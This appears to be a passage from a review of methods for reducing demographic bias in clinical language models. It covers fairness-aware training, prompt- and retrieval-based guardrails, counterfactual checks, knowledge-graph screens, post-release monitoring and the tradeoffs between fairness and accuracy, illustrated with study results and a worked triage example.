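Demir and colleagues looked for a way to stop reinforcement learning from increasing bias. Their best method compares the answers for two patients directly. Suppose x is a prompt about a woman and x′ is the same prompt about a man. The software takes the model's answers for the man, swaps the gendered words so that they refer to a woman, and scores them under the woman's prompt. It then compares their average reward with that of the answers the model wrote for her:

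Penalty = ½ × (average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)))²

Here r is the reward, y and y′ are the answers for the woman and the man, and τ swaps the words. A second term does the same under the man's prompt. If the woman's own answers average 8 and the man's rewritten answers average 10, the penalty is 2, and closing the gap reduces it. Scoring both sets under one prompt cancels any general preference the reward model has for prompts about men.

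The team trained only on pairs that should get the same answer, about half of them from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. The model ended up about as helpful as one with ordinary training, and AI judges rated its answers as more even-handed. Bias still grew during training, but more slowly. In a further experiment, the team added pairs that should get different answers but applied the fairness penalty only to the pairs that should get the same answer. The quality of the answers that should differ didn't decline, which suggests that this kind of training needn't erase warranted differences.

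Another solution is to make the reward model itself fair. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train it to satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds or counterfactual fairness. They prove that the fairness of the rewards carries over to the language model that learns from them.

### EquityGuard

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, work on the model's internal representations instead of its answers. Their system, EquityGuard, uses contrastive learning, which pulls some inputs together inside the model and pushes others apart. Each training example has three versions of a question:

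- The anchor doesn't mention the patient's group: "A 40-year-old patient with Type 2 Diabetes" whose blood sugar stays high despite the drug metformin.
- The positive version adds one descriptor, making the patient African American.
- The negative version adds a further descriptor, a low-income background.

Training adds this loss to the ordinary loss for the task, with a weight of 0.1:

Contrastive loss = max(0, m + d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative))

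The distance d measures how differently the model represents two versions, and the margin m is set to 1. The loss pulls the representation of the African American patient towards the anchor and pushes that of the low-income patient away.

The push is hard to justify, because the best treatment for the two patients may well be the same. A model that ignored both descriptors would represent all three versions identically, so both distances would be zero and the loss would be 1. If the model kept the African American patient at zero but moved the low-income patient to a distance of 1, the loss would fall to zero. The objective therefore rewards the model for representing the low-income patient differently. The ordinary loss works against this, because it still trains the model to answer each version correctly.

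Ji and colleagues first tested EquityGuard on matching patients to clinical trials. They used a score that reaches 100% when the most suitable trials come first. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Patient described as | Without EquityGuard | With EquityGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No descriptor | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Black | 68.8% | 70.6% |
| Asian | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| Native American | 67.7% | 70.1% |
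| Low-income | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| Homeless | 66.8% | 71.3% |
| Disabled | 79.1% | 59.9% |

The scores for race and sex moved much closer together, partly because the highest ones fell. But among the social descriptors, the score for disabled patients dropped by 19 points, and in a second model, Mistral, the score for low-income patients dropped by 17. Negative examples often add a social descriptor, so pushing the model away from them may have contributed to these drops. The test used only 183 patient descriptions, so chance may also have contributed.

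Results on medical exam questions were better. Llama's average error rate fell from 21.2% to 19.8%, and its rate on questions about Black patients fell from 22.0% to 20.3%. Most groups improved by similar amounts, so the model's overall accuracy improved more than the gaps between groups narrowed. Llama still got 32.2% of questions about disabled patients wrong, compared with 12.7% of those about low-income patients. GPT-4's error rates for these two groups were nearly the same as Llama's, so the questions about each group may differ in difficulty.

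### Models that read images

An X-ray carries information about the patient's group, even though it contains no words for a developer to swap. In tests by Bhosale and colleagues, existing software identified sex and race from chest X-rays with scores of 0.95 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that writes reports can use the same signals as shortcuts.

FairLLaVA tries to remove these signals. A small classifier learns to guess the patient's age group, sex and race from the report-writing model's activations. The software then holds the classifier fixed and trains the model to make its guesses useless:

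Penalty = average log φ(aᵢ | hᵢ) − average log φ(aᵢ | hⱼ)

Here aᵢ is a patient's true group, hᵢ is the model's activations for that patient's image, and hⱼ is its activations for another patient's image. φ is the probability the classifier gives to group aᵢ. If the classifier gives "female" an 80% probability for a woman's X-ray and 50% for each of the other images, the penalty is log 0.8 − log 0.5 = 0.47. If it can't tell the images apart, the penalty is zero. The two steps alternate throughout training, which also uses the ordinary loss for writing accurate reports.

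The next table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model without fairness training. RadGraph measures how well the generated report agrees with the real one on findings and their location, and GREEN penalises clinically significant errors. Each gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| | RadGraph, LLaVA-Rad | RadGraph, FairLLaVA | GREEN, LLaVA-Rad | GREEN, FairLLaVA |
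| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race gap | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Age gap | 20.0 | 5.6 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Sex gap | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Overall score | 29.8 | 28.5 | 35.8 | 34.3 |

Five of the six gaps narrowed and overall quality fell slightly, but the race gap on GREEN widened. Targeting only age or only race often worsened the balance of fairness and quality for other characteristics, so the researchers recommend treating all of them together. On a Spanish collection, the age gap on GREEN hardly changed, from 31.5 to 30.5.

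Removing information about a patient's group could also erase real differences in disease. Bhosale and colleagues checked for this and found only modest changes. For example, fluid around the lungs appeared in 82% of the real reports for Black patients and 87% of the generated ones. But they checked only findings present in at least 70% of a group's reports, so the model might still have lost rarer patterns.

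*EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) leaves the signals in place and changes how much each group counts during reinforcement learning. It divides a group's training signal by √N × r, where N is the group's number of cases and r is its average reward, so groups that are small or earn low rewards count for more. If one group has 100 times as many cases as another and both earn similar rewards, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from about 1% to 9%.

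Researchers trained models on seven collections of scans and skin photographs. In one model, QoQ-Med3-8B, the gap in sensitivity between groups fell from 10.4 to 5.5, and overall accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.7%, but the gap in predictive value between groups grew from 16.6 to 22.7. In Google's MedGemma-4B, the gap in predictive value halved, but the gap in sensitivity stayed about the same. These results show the conflict between fairness criteria in practice.

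Dai and colleagues also tried a version for data without age or sex labels, which groups cases by how well the model answers them. On a measure that combines missed and false findings, this version reduced the gap between groups in QoQ-Med3 but increased it in MedGemma, so it may not help hospitals whose records lack these labels.

### What a hospital can apply

| Method | Fairness criterion | Groups | Gains on new tasks | Access needed |
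| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched cases (Benkirane and colleagues) | Equal accuracy and similar explanations | Gender, ethnicity | Not shown; tests used the same kind of case | A fine-tuning service |
| Preference training (Poulain and colleagues) | Counterfactual invariance | Race, ethnicity, gender | Yes, on pain, referral and triage | Model parameters |
| Reward comparison (Demir and colleagues) | Counterfactual invariance | Black and white, female and male | Yes, on general fairness tests | Parameters and a reward model |
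| EquityGuard (Ji and colleagues) | Equal opportunity, demographic parity | Race, sex, six social groups | Not shown; tests used the two training tasks | Parameters and activations |
| FairLLaVA (Bhosale and colleagues) | Equal report quality | Age, sex, race | Not shown; separate training for each dataset | Parameters, activations and group labels |
| EQPO (Dai and colleagues) | Equal diagnostic performance | Age, sex | Not shown; tests used the seven training datasets | Parameters; labels optional |

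Nearly all of these methods require access to the model's parameters, because training involves calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss. A hospital that uses a closed model sends text to a company's servers and gets text back, so it can't make this calculation, read the activations or add a fairness term to the objective.

Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o mini. The customer uploads examples and chooses a few settings, while the company controls the model and the training objective. Matched cases work with these services because they are ordinary training examples. Poulain and colleagues suggest that their method could also work on a frozen model by training numbers that are added to its prompt. But that training would still require calculations through the model's internals, which a closed service doesn't normally allow.

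A hospital also can't be sure that a repair to a closed model will last. As Young and Matthews point out, outsiders don't control such a model's parameters or updates. If the company replaces the model, the hospital has to repeat the training and the audit.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes three options for hospitals, which are to license a complete cloud model, fine-tune an open one locally, or buy a commercial service for a single task. Young and Matthews report that hospitals increasingly run open models on their own hardware, for privacy and cost. The computing can be affordable, as FairLLaVA's training on the larger X-ray collection took about 17 hours on eight graphics processors. A hospital training its own model would also need reliable group labels for some methods, clinicians to decide which differences between groups are warranted, and a new audit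 afterwards. A hospital that stays with a closed model can ask the supplier for audit results on the hospital's own tasks and add its own checks on prompts and answers.

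## Guardrails that check questions and answers in use

A hospital that can't retrain a model can still control what the model receives and what happens to its answers. In an invented example, a triage nurse gives the model these details about a patient and asks how urgent the case is and what to do first. Rosa Alvarez, 67, is uninsured and needs a Spanish interpreter. She has had chest tightness and sweating for two hours. She has diabetes and had a hysterectomy in 2009. Her husband thinks she is anxious. These symptoms may mean a heart attack, so a good answer would rate the case as very urgent and call for an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, within ten minutes.

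### Removing descriptors from the question

Software can delete the words that identify a patient's group from a question before the model receives it. The strictest version would remove the patient's name, age, sex, insurance and language, leaving only, for example, that "a patient" has chest tightness.

Some of those words are medically useful. Chest pain is more likely to come from the heart at 67 than at 17, and staff need to know that a patient needs an interpreter because a medical history taken without one may be wrong. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) argues that hiding sex and race is reasonable in triage, where they shouldn't affect priority, but not in every task, because some symptoms differ between the sexes. But sex can affect priority in triage too, because sudden pain low in the abdomen is more urgent in a young woman, who might have a pregnancy outside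 the womb.

In the triage audit by Young and Matthews, most models agreed with nurses less often after the name, age and sex were removed. DeepSeek's agreement fell from 36.4% to 31.5% and Nemotron's from 35.2% to 26.7%, while Gemini's fell by less than one percentage point. The missing ages may explain part of the decline.

Before removal, DeepSeek rated the woman in a pair less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Afterwards the ratio was 1.00, but the two texts in each pair were then identical, so the remaining differences would split about evenly however biased the model was. This kind of test can't show whether a model still gives real women worse advice because of other clues in their records, such as "hysterectomy" and "husband" in the example, since both copies contain the same clues.

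In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much information about race remains in nurses' notes after explicit mentions of it are removed. They deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from 4.2 million notes on about 58,000 patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York, then trained small models to tell Black patients from white patients. The best scores were 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

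Some clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common in Black patients. Others suggested unequal care. "Bruising" and "reddened" pointed to a white patient, perhaps because nurses missed bruising on darker skin. "Difficult" pointed to a Black patient in Boston, as did "demanding" in New York. Deleting the 25 most revealing words for each race lowered the Boston score only to 0.73.

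The team also simulated a treatment that eligible white patients received more often than eligible Black patients, and trained a model on notes without racial terms to predict who received it. A gap of 30 percentage points in the training data produced a gap of nearly 10 points in the model's recommendations. Removing racial terms therefore reduced the inherited bias but didn't eliminate it. The simulation used a simple statistical model, and a large language model might pick up more of the remaining clues to race.

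*DAIQ* (2025) found that several language models readily inferred people's demographic details from questions that didn't state them. Instructing the models not to guess sharply reduced this, with the smallest reduction for education. However, this shows only that the models stated fewer guesses. A model that declines to name a patient's sex may still give the advice it associates with that sex.

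Indirect clues can also change triage. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 such clues, each in a positive and a negative form. Some words changed the model's severity rating in both forms, so the model may be reacting partly to extra text rather than to a particular group.

A patient's way of talking can affect how accurately a model answers. According to *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), clinical models lose accuracy when patients tell their own stories. The stories mention no race or income, so deleting such details can't fix the problem. Software could instead have one model rewrite the account as a neutral summary before another model answers it, but the summary might leave out a symptom, and the model that writes it might be biased too.

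It seems best to decide for each task which patient details to remove. For Rosa Alvarez, the software could hide her name and insurance, keep her age and sex, and send the request for an interpreter directly to staff.

### Telling the model to be fair

Software can also add a standing instruction to ignore irrelevant details. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested one on six leading models of late 2025. They wrote two epilepsy cases, each in two versions. In the diagnosis case, the patient was a male banker from Texas in one version and an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes and a strong smell in the other. Both patients had fallen and shaken uncontrollably three times and had normal test results.

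The instruction to the model was to imagine that the irrelevant facts were different, and to answer with those facts removed. Each model answered each version ten times. The table shows how often it gave the correct diagnosis, epilepsy.

| Model | Banker | Undocumented woman | Banker, with instruction | Undocumented woman, with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
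| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

On average, the gap between the two patients fell from 45 to 27 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose from 36% to 55%. In the other case, about changing a medicine after a further seizure, the gap fell from 25 to 8 points and accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

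The instruction had opposite effects on different models, which the averages don't show. It worked perfectly for Gemini and GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped giving the woman the right diagnosis altogether. Grok's gap shrank mainly because its answers for the banker got much worse, an effect known as levelling down. Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap before the instruction only because it was wrong every time.

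Two cases are too few to predict how an instruction will work elsewhere. The two versions also differed in sex, nationality, immigration status, job and hygiene, so the results don't show which of these differences affected the models' answers. Sex is not clearly irrelevant, since attacks that look like epilepsy but have psychological causes are more common in women. The instruction also relies on the model to identify what is irrelevant, and the associations that cause the bias may influence that judgment.

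Young and Matthews tested a more direct instruction on their pairs of triage cases, telling the models to use only clinical severity and not to let demographics influence them. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy, but DeepSeek's hardly changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. The share of pairs given different urgency levels rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano.

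Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction may draw a model's attention to demographics. The instruction may also have made these two models less consistent in general, which can't be ruled out because the study didn't measure random variation in either of them. But GPT-4.1-Nano's changes were too lopsided to be chance. With the instruction, it rated the man as less urgent more often than it did the woman, so the instruction introduced a bias against men even though it was meant to remove bias.

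Asking for step-by-step reasoning has mixed results too. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) found that it reduced bias in decisions about pain relief, and *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* reports that it also reduced bias in triage, sometimes to zero. In the audit by Young and Matthews, it reduced all five models' agreement with nurses, and four models more often gave the two patients in a pair different urgency levels. Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent level, which limits how often paired patients can get different levels but makes the triage useless.

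Differences in the prompts may explain the disagreement. Poulain and colleagues gave the models worked examples with explanations, while Young and Matthews only listed the steps to follow. A hospital would have to test the exact prompt and model it uses, and retest after each update.

### Showing the model a similar case

An example in a prompt can be more specific than an instruction. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, used examples to help Qwen3-32B, an open model, predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. They collected about 400 cases in which the model had predicted the outcome wrongly. For each new patient, software searches these cases for a close match and adds it to the prompt with the actual outcome. About 30% of patients have no close enough match, so the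 model gets no example for them.

The table shows the share of deaths that the model failed to predict in a separate group of patients.

| Group | Standard prompt | Fairness instruction | Similar case added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 30.6% | 33.6% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| White patients | 25.1% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| Black patients | 19.3% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| Aged 18–59 | 14.3% | 19.1% | 17.0% |
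| Aged 60 and over | 32.3% | 35.5% | 29.6% |

The plain fairness instruction made predictions worse for all six groups. Adding a similar case almost closed the gaps by sex and between Black and white patients, and raised the score for ranking all patients by risk from 0.806 to 0.873. The age gap remained large, at almost 13 percentage points.

The racial gap narrowed because the model missed more deaths among Black patients while its results for white patients stayed the same, yet the paper presents the smaller gap as a success. The paper also reports that the model predicted 85% of all deaths with this method, which is impossible if it missed about 26% of deaths among both men and women. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the method needs an independent test before a hospital relies on it.

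Case-based prompting can also conflict with removing descriptors, because the software uses age, sex and race to find matching cases. In one example, the model lowered a 57-year-old Asian man's estimated risk of death from 55% to 45%, partly because it had overestimated risk for similar non-white patients. This adjustment might correct a real error, but it also means race changed the prediction.

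### Giving the model documents

Retrieval could add a chest pain guideline to the nurse's question, which would make the model more likely to recommend an ECG. Because the guideline sets the same standard for everyone, it might also reduce bias. But if the search terms include "woman" or "anxious", the software might fetch an article about panic attacks for Rosa Alvarez and one about heart attacks for a man with the same symptoms. Leaving such descriptors out of the search terms would reduce this risk.

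*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* tested how retrieval affected GPT-4o Mini, using exam questions whose correct answer didn't depend on the patient's sex or ethnicity. Without retrieval, the model got 69% to 71% of the questions right. With passages from textbooks and StatPearls, an online medical reference, its accuracy rose to the low to mid 70s and didn't differ significantly between groups.

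The result is reassuring but imprecise. The study used 300 pairs of questions for sex and 300 for ethnicity, so a gap would have to reach about seven percentage points to be statistically significant in the test it used. Exam questions also leave less room for bias than a decision about how long a patient can wait.

Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, compared five models on race and diagnosis and concluded that a retrieval-based workflow may reduce some forms of explicit racial bias. So there is some evidence that retrieval reduces bias, and little that it makes bias worse, provided that the retrieved documents are sound.

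### Comparing answers under several descriptors

A counterfactual audit tests a model on a collection of cases before release. The same method could check one patient's answer while the patient waits:

1. The software writes several versions of the question. Aljohani and colleagues did this by leaving the clinical text alone and adding one phrase, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services". For Rosa Alvarez, there might be four versions: the original, one with no descriptors, one with insurance and one in which she speaks English.
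2. The model answers each version five times, with the settings it normally uses.
3. A second model reduces each answer to a few decisions, such as the urgency level, tests and treatment. It also notes any stereotyped comments about the patient's group.
4. The software compares the versions, and counts a difference only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same version.
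5. It looks up each remaining difference in the hospital's list of warranted differences. Calling an interpreter would be on the list, but a lower urgency level would not.
6. If a difference is unexplained, the software sends the conflicting answers to a clinician. An urgent patient can't wait for this, so staff should act on the more urgent answer in the meantime.

Changing the patient's sex is harder. The software would have to change the husband to a wife and remove the hysterectomy from every version, which might remove relevant information. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases from their paired tests because those cases involved conditions linked to one sex.

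Running four versions five times each takes 20 calls, and sorting the answers with the second model takes another 20, so the check takes 40 model calls instead of one. The system that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested makes five calls per case, so 20 runs would take 100 calls before any sorting. In their separate audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 short answers, or about 0.04 cents each. At that price, 40 calls cost less than two cents, though long answers from a flagship model would cost far more. The versions can be run at the same time, which limits the delay.

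The repeats are necessary because a single run of each version would produce frequent false alarms. If a system makes six decisions, and each has an independent 8.7% chance of differing between two runs, at least one will differ in about 42% of cases.

Yet five runs can reveal only large differences. If a model recommends an ECG in all five runs of one version, chance remains a plausible explanation unless it does so in at most one run of the other. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 runs of each version. The check could therefore miss a modest bias even if it affects thousands of patients.

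Asking the model whether a descriptor mattered would take less work, but its answer may be wrong. Purkayastha and colleagues asked a model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would change its answer. In one example, the model changed a 24-year-old man to a woman. An automated judge gave the change full marks for plausibility, but the model's answer stayed the same.

The full check is still only a proposal in medicine. Young and Matthews describe a simpler form, which runs each case with both sexes and takes the more common answer, but they don't report results for it, and if the two answers differ, neither is more common. The most similar method, FACTER, comes from software that recommends products or films. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026) re-examines this method, which treats recommendations as fair if their content stays stable when the user's gender, age or occupation changes.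 FACTER needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a similar check could work with a closed medical model.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

Suppose the model replies that Rosa Alvarez probably has heartburn or anxiety, that an antacid can relieve heartburn, and that she can wait. A knowledge graph, which stores relations such as "antacid – treats – heartburn", can check the medical claims in this answer. The screen that Alber and colleagues proposed works in four steps:

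1. Software extracts each claim from the answer as two concepts and the relation between them.
2. It matches the concepts to entries in the graph, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same thing.
3. It looks for the claimed relation between those entries.
4. If the relation isn't there, it flags the passage as possibly harmful.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, a measure called recall, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

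F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 0.857 and a recall of 0.919 give a precision of 0.857 × 0.919 ÷ (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) = 0.80, so about one in five flagged passages was harmless. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a precision of 81.3%, slightly higher than the calculated value. Precision would be lower where harmful answers are rarer.

According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, the screen runs in almost real time. Because it looks up fixed relations, its decisions are easier to trace than those of a second language model.

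The screen's main weakness is that a true claim can be missing from the graph. If regulators approved a drug last month, the screen would flag a correct recommendation to use it until somebody updated the graph. Disputed claims are harder still, because doctors may reasonably disagree about whether a treatment works, but a relation is either in the graph or not. An old graph can also approve outdated medicine. One built from papers published before 2021 might support the race-based kidney formula.

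A simple relation also leaves out conditions. "Metformin treats diabetes" is true, but the drug can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys are failing. A hospital could send flagged claims about recent drugs to a pharmacist, but the guardrail won't flag a correct relation when the patient is an exception to it.

The screen would miss the worst fault in the answer about Rosa Alvarez, the missing ECG. It checks only the claims an answer makes, and the claim that antacids relieve heartburn is true. This is a serious gap, because most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* were omissions. The screen also can't detect unequal treatment. If the model recommended an ECG for a man and an antacid for a woman with the same symptoms, both answers could contain only true statements.

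### Blocking topics and toxic language

Many companies use general guardrail software with their chatbots. Gangavarapu (2024), in *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI*, describes the main products:

- Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that sorts questions and answers into safe and unsafe, using categories such as violence and hate speech.
- NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails compares a user's message with stored examples and steers the conversation according to rules the developer wrote.
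- Guardrails AI checks whether an answer has the right format and follows set rules, and can ask the model to try again.
- OpenAI and Microsoft offer filters that score text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm.

Gangavarapu's comparison table lists fairness among the abilities of Llama Guard and Guardrails AI. In practice, fairness here means catching prejudiced language, because these products examine one exchange at a time. The answer about Rosa Alvarez would pass their checks because it is polite, stays on the subject and contains no slur.

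Gangavarapu also proposes a medical system that combines Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails with retrieval from the US drug regulator's database and PubMed. The system extracts drug names and medical terms from an answer, checks that they exist, and prompts the model to correct any that don't. This could catch an invented drug, but it would miss a real drug recommended for the wrong patient.

The products have changed since 2024, but better detection of offensive language wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model recommends an ECG within ten minutes for 60% of men and 50% of women with similar chest pain. Many of these patients are borderline cases, so a doctor could defend almost every answer on its own. The unfairness is visible only when the two percentages are compared.

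### What a clinician can catch

The nurse is the last check before the answer affects Rosa Alvarez. Young and Matthews recommend that a clinician confirm every rating at the two most urgent levels. That would limit false alarms, but it would miss the bias they found in DeepSeek and Gemini, which rated women as less urgent than men. Reviewers should also check a sample of the lower ratings, especially for chest pain.

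A nurse also sees one patient at a time, so when the patient is a woman, the nurse can't know what the model would have recommended for a man. The model's explanation may not help, because it can give ordinary clinical reasons for advice that changed because of a descriptor, such as the patient's sex. If a company discloses the model's reasoning, a second model can check it for signs of outside influence, but the leading companies withhold that reasoning.

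Adam and colleagues tested whether physicians can recognise the clues a model might use to infer a patient's race. They gave 42 physicians ten notes each with the racial terms removed, half about Black patients and half about white patients, and asked them to judge each patient's race. The physicians were right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. When they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time. If a model inferred race from such a note and changed its advice, a physician reading the same note would probably not notice.

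This evidence is indirect, because the physicians judged race, not the quality of advice. They might still reject a bad recommendation even if they didn't know why the model made it. But clinicians can miss even open prejudice, as most raters did with Med-PaLM 2's false claim about skin thickness. Showing the nurse the answers for other versions of the case would do more to reveal unequal treatment than asking for extra vigilance.

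### Monitoring after release

A modest bias shows up only across many patients, so a hospital has to keep looking for it after the model is in use. For each case, it would record the model's version and recommendation, what staff decided, the eventual diagnosis and the patient's group. If the hospital hides group descriptors from the model, it still needs to keep them in a separate record so that it can compare groups later.

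Monitoring real patients is slow because reliably detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 50% takes nearly 400 patients with similar symptoms in each group. An emergency department that sees 40 women with those symptoms a month would need almost ten months, and the supplier might have replaced the model by then.

Replaying stored cases is faster. Each night, or after every update, software could rerun several hundred recent cases with different descriptors and compare the results. Young and Matthews recommend continuing such tests after release, with displays that track flip rates for each group of patients. These should also show the direction of the changes. A replay tests only the model, though, so the hospital still needs records of real patients to see whether staff corrected its errors or added their own.

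Young and Matthews also suggest returning to triage without the model when its confidence is low or staff often disagree with it. Disagreement can be hard to interpret, because if nurses underestimate women's chest pain, a fairer model will disagree with them more often. The patients' eventual diagnoses can show whether the nurses or the model was right.

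## When enforcing fairness costs accuracy and when it does not

A guardrail that makes a model's advice more equal across groups can raise or lower the model's accuracy, depending on why the advice differed. It removes errors if it corrects the model's underestimate of one group's illness, but adds errors if it forces the same advice on groups with different medical needs. When the right advice is uncertain, the measured effect on accuracy depends on the standard the testers choose.

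### Correcting an error

Suppose 100 women and 100 men have heart attacks, and a model rates 80 of the women and 90 of the men as urgent. If a guardrail gets the model to rate ten more of these women as urgent, it closes the gap and removes ten errors. Overall accuracy rises unless the guardrail also causes ten or more false alarms among women.

The effect is simplest in exam questions. If a model gets 80% of questions right when the patient is white and 70% when the same patient is Black, raising the second figure to 80% raises the average from 75% to 80%. Developers could gain accuracy in the same way by closing the gaps between groups that Young and Matthews cite from *FairMedQA*, except for the part of those gaps that is due to chance.

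### Forcing equal rates on unequal needs

In the earlier scan example, the disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The model recommends scans for 260 of the 1,000 people in group A and 180 of the 1,000 in group B. Suppose a hospital enforces demographic parity by recommending scans for 22% of each group, which keeps the total at 440. The crudest way to do this is to withdraw 40 recommendations at random in group A and add 40 at random in group B.

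Of the 260 people recommended for scans in group A, 180 are ill, so the hospital withdraws about 40 × 180/260 = 28 recommendations from ill people. In group B, only 10 of the 820 people without a recommendation are ill, so the 40 extra scans find about 40 × 10/820 = 0.5 of them on average.

Missed cases in group A rise from 20 to about 48, which lowers the model's sensitivity there from 90% to 76%. Group B gets 40 more scans, nearly all of them unnecessary. Across both groups, the share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 87.3%.

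A less crude method would be to withdraw the model's least confident recommendations. If only 12 of those 40 people were ill, the hospital would miss 12 more cases instead of 28. But even a perfect model would lose accuracy under demographic parity. It would recommend scans only for the people who are ill, who make up 20% of group A and 10% of group B. If both rates were set at 15%, the hospital would miss 50 ill people in group A and scan 50 healthy people in group B.

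The loss of accuracy comes from the choice of fairness criterion. The original model already satisfies equalised odds, so a hospital that enforced it wouldn't have to change anything. Ahsan and Wallace avoid demographic parity in their tests because it can make a model ignore relevant clinical facts that happen to be associated with race.

### When the right answer is uncertain

Accuracy means agreement with a reference standard, which may be wrong. An earlier version of the scan example assumed that doctors diagnosed only half of the ill people in group B. In that version, 100 of the 820 people without a recommendation are ill, but the records show only 10. Scanning 40 of these 820 people at random would find about five who are ill. An evaluation based on the records would count most of those five scans as unnecessary, so it would exaggerate how much parity reduces accuracy.

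Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found that the labels in a widely used X-ray collection, which software had produced from radiologists' reports, were often wrong. A radiologist on the team read 1,200 reports labelled "no finding" (no sign of disease) and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were about equally reliable across sexes and ethnic groups, but least reliable for patients over 80. The models also performed worst for these patients, and bad labels may explain part of their lower performance. Forcing a model to score equally well at every age would partly mean fitting it to the software's mistakes.

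Experts sometimes disagree about the standard for judging an answer correct. *FairMedQA* cites a Claude model's use of a race-based lung formula as an error that gave inaccurate results for Black patients. The same answer would be correct if patients were compared with healthy people of the same race, but a standard based on patients' risk of death would favour the newer formula, which does not use race.

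### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains how cancer screening can unintentionally lead to levelling down, where groups are made equal only by serving one of them worse.

Suppose a model detects 92% of cancers in white patients and 80% in Black patients. The developer sets it to flag more borderline cases among Black patients, which raises their detection rate to 86% but causes more false alarms. Raising it further would cause more false alarms than the hospital can accept. The developer could close the remaining gap by flagging fewer borderline cases among white patients, until the model detects only 86% of their cancers too. That would not help any Black patients, and the model would miss 60 more cancers for every 1,000 white patients with cancer.

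Many fairness methods both raise results for the worse-served group and lower them for the better-served group, because they aim to make two numbers equal with the smallest loss of overall accuracy. Changing a borderline decision loses little accuracy, since the model was likely to be wrong about it anyway. Changing borderline decisions in both groups therefore loses less accuracy than helping the worse-served group alone, which would soon require changing higher-confidence decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both toolkits narrowed the gap partly by lowering results for the better-served group.

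A loss to the better-served group is levelling down only if nobody gains from it. If a hospital has one free intensive care bed, refusing it to a patient from one group lets a patient from the other have it. But a warning about a possible heart attack isn't scarce, so withholding it from a man doesn't help any woman.

Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justified in practice. One possible defence is that it gives the better-served group a reason to demand improvements for everyone, but in cancer screening this would mean missing cancers to create political pressure.

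Studies often report only the gap between groups, which makes it easy to overlook a model that performs poorly for all of them. In X-ray tests by Bhosale and colleagues, the general model Qwen2.5-7B had a racial gap of only 1.9 points on the GREEN score for report quality, compared with 10.0 for their own FairLLaVA. But Qwen's reports scored poorly for every group, averaging 16.1 points, while FairLLaVA's averaged 34.3.

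Combining quality and fairness into one number doesn't solve this. Bhosale and colleagues divide the overall score by one plus the gap, which gives Qwen 16.1 ÷ 2.9 = 5.6 and FairLLaVA 34.3 ÷ 11.0 = 3.1, so Qwen ranks higher despite its lower overall score. They acknowledge that such results come from small gaps combined with poor overall performance, not from real gains in fairness.

### Evidence from older clinical models

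Before language models became common in medicine, researchers tested fairness penalties on models that made a single prediction. These models minimised a sum:

Objective = prediction error + λ × unfairness

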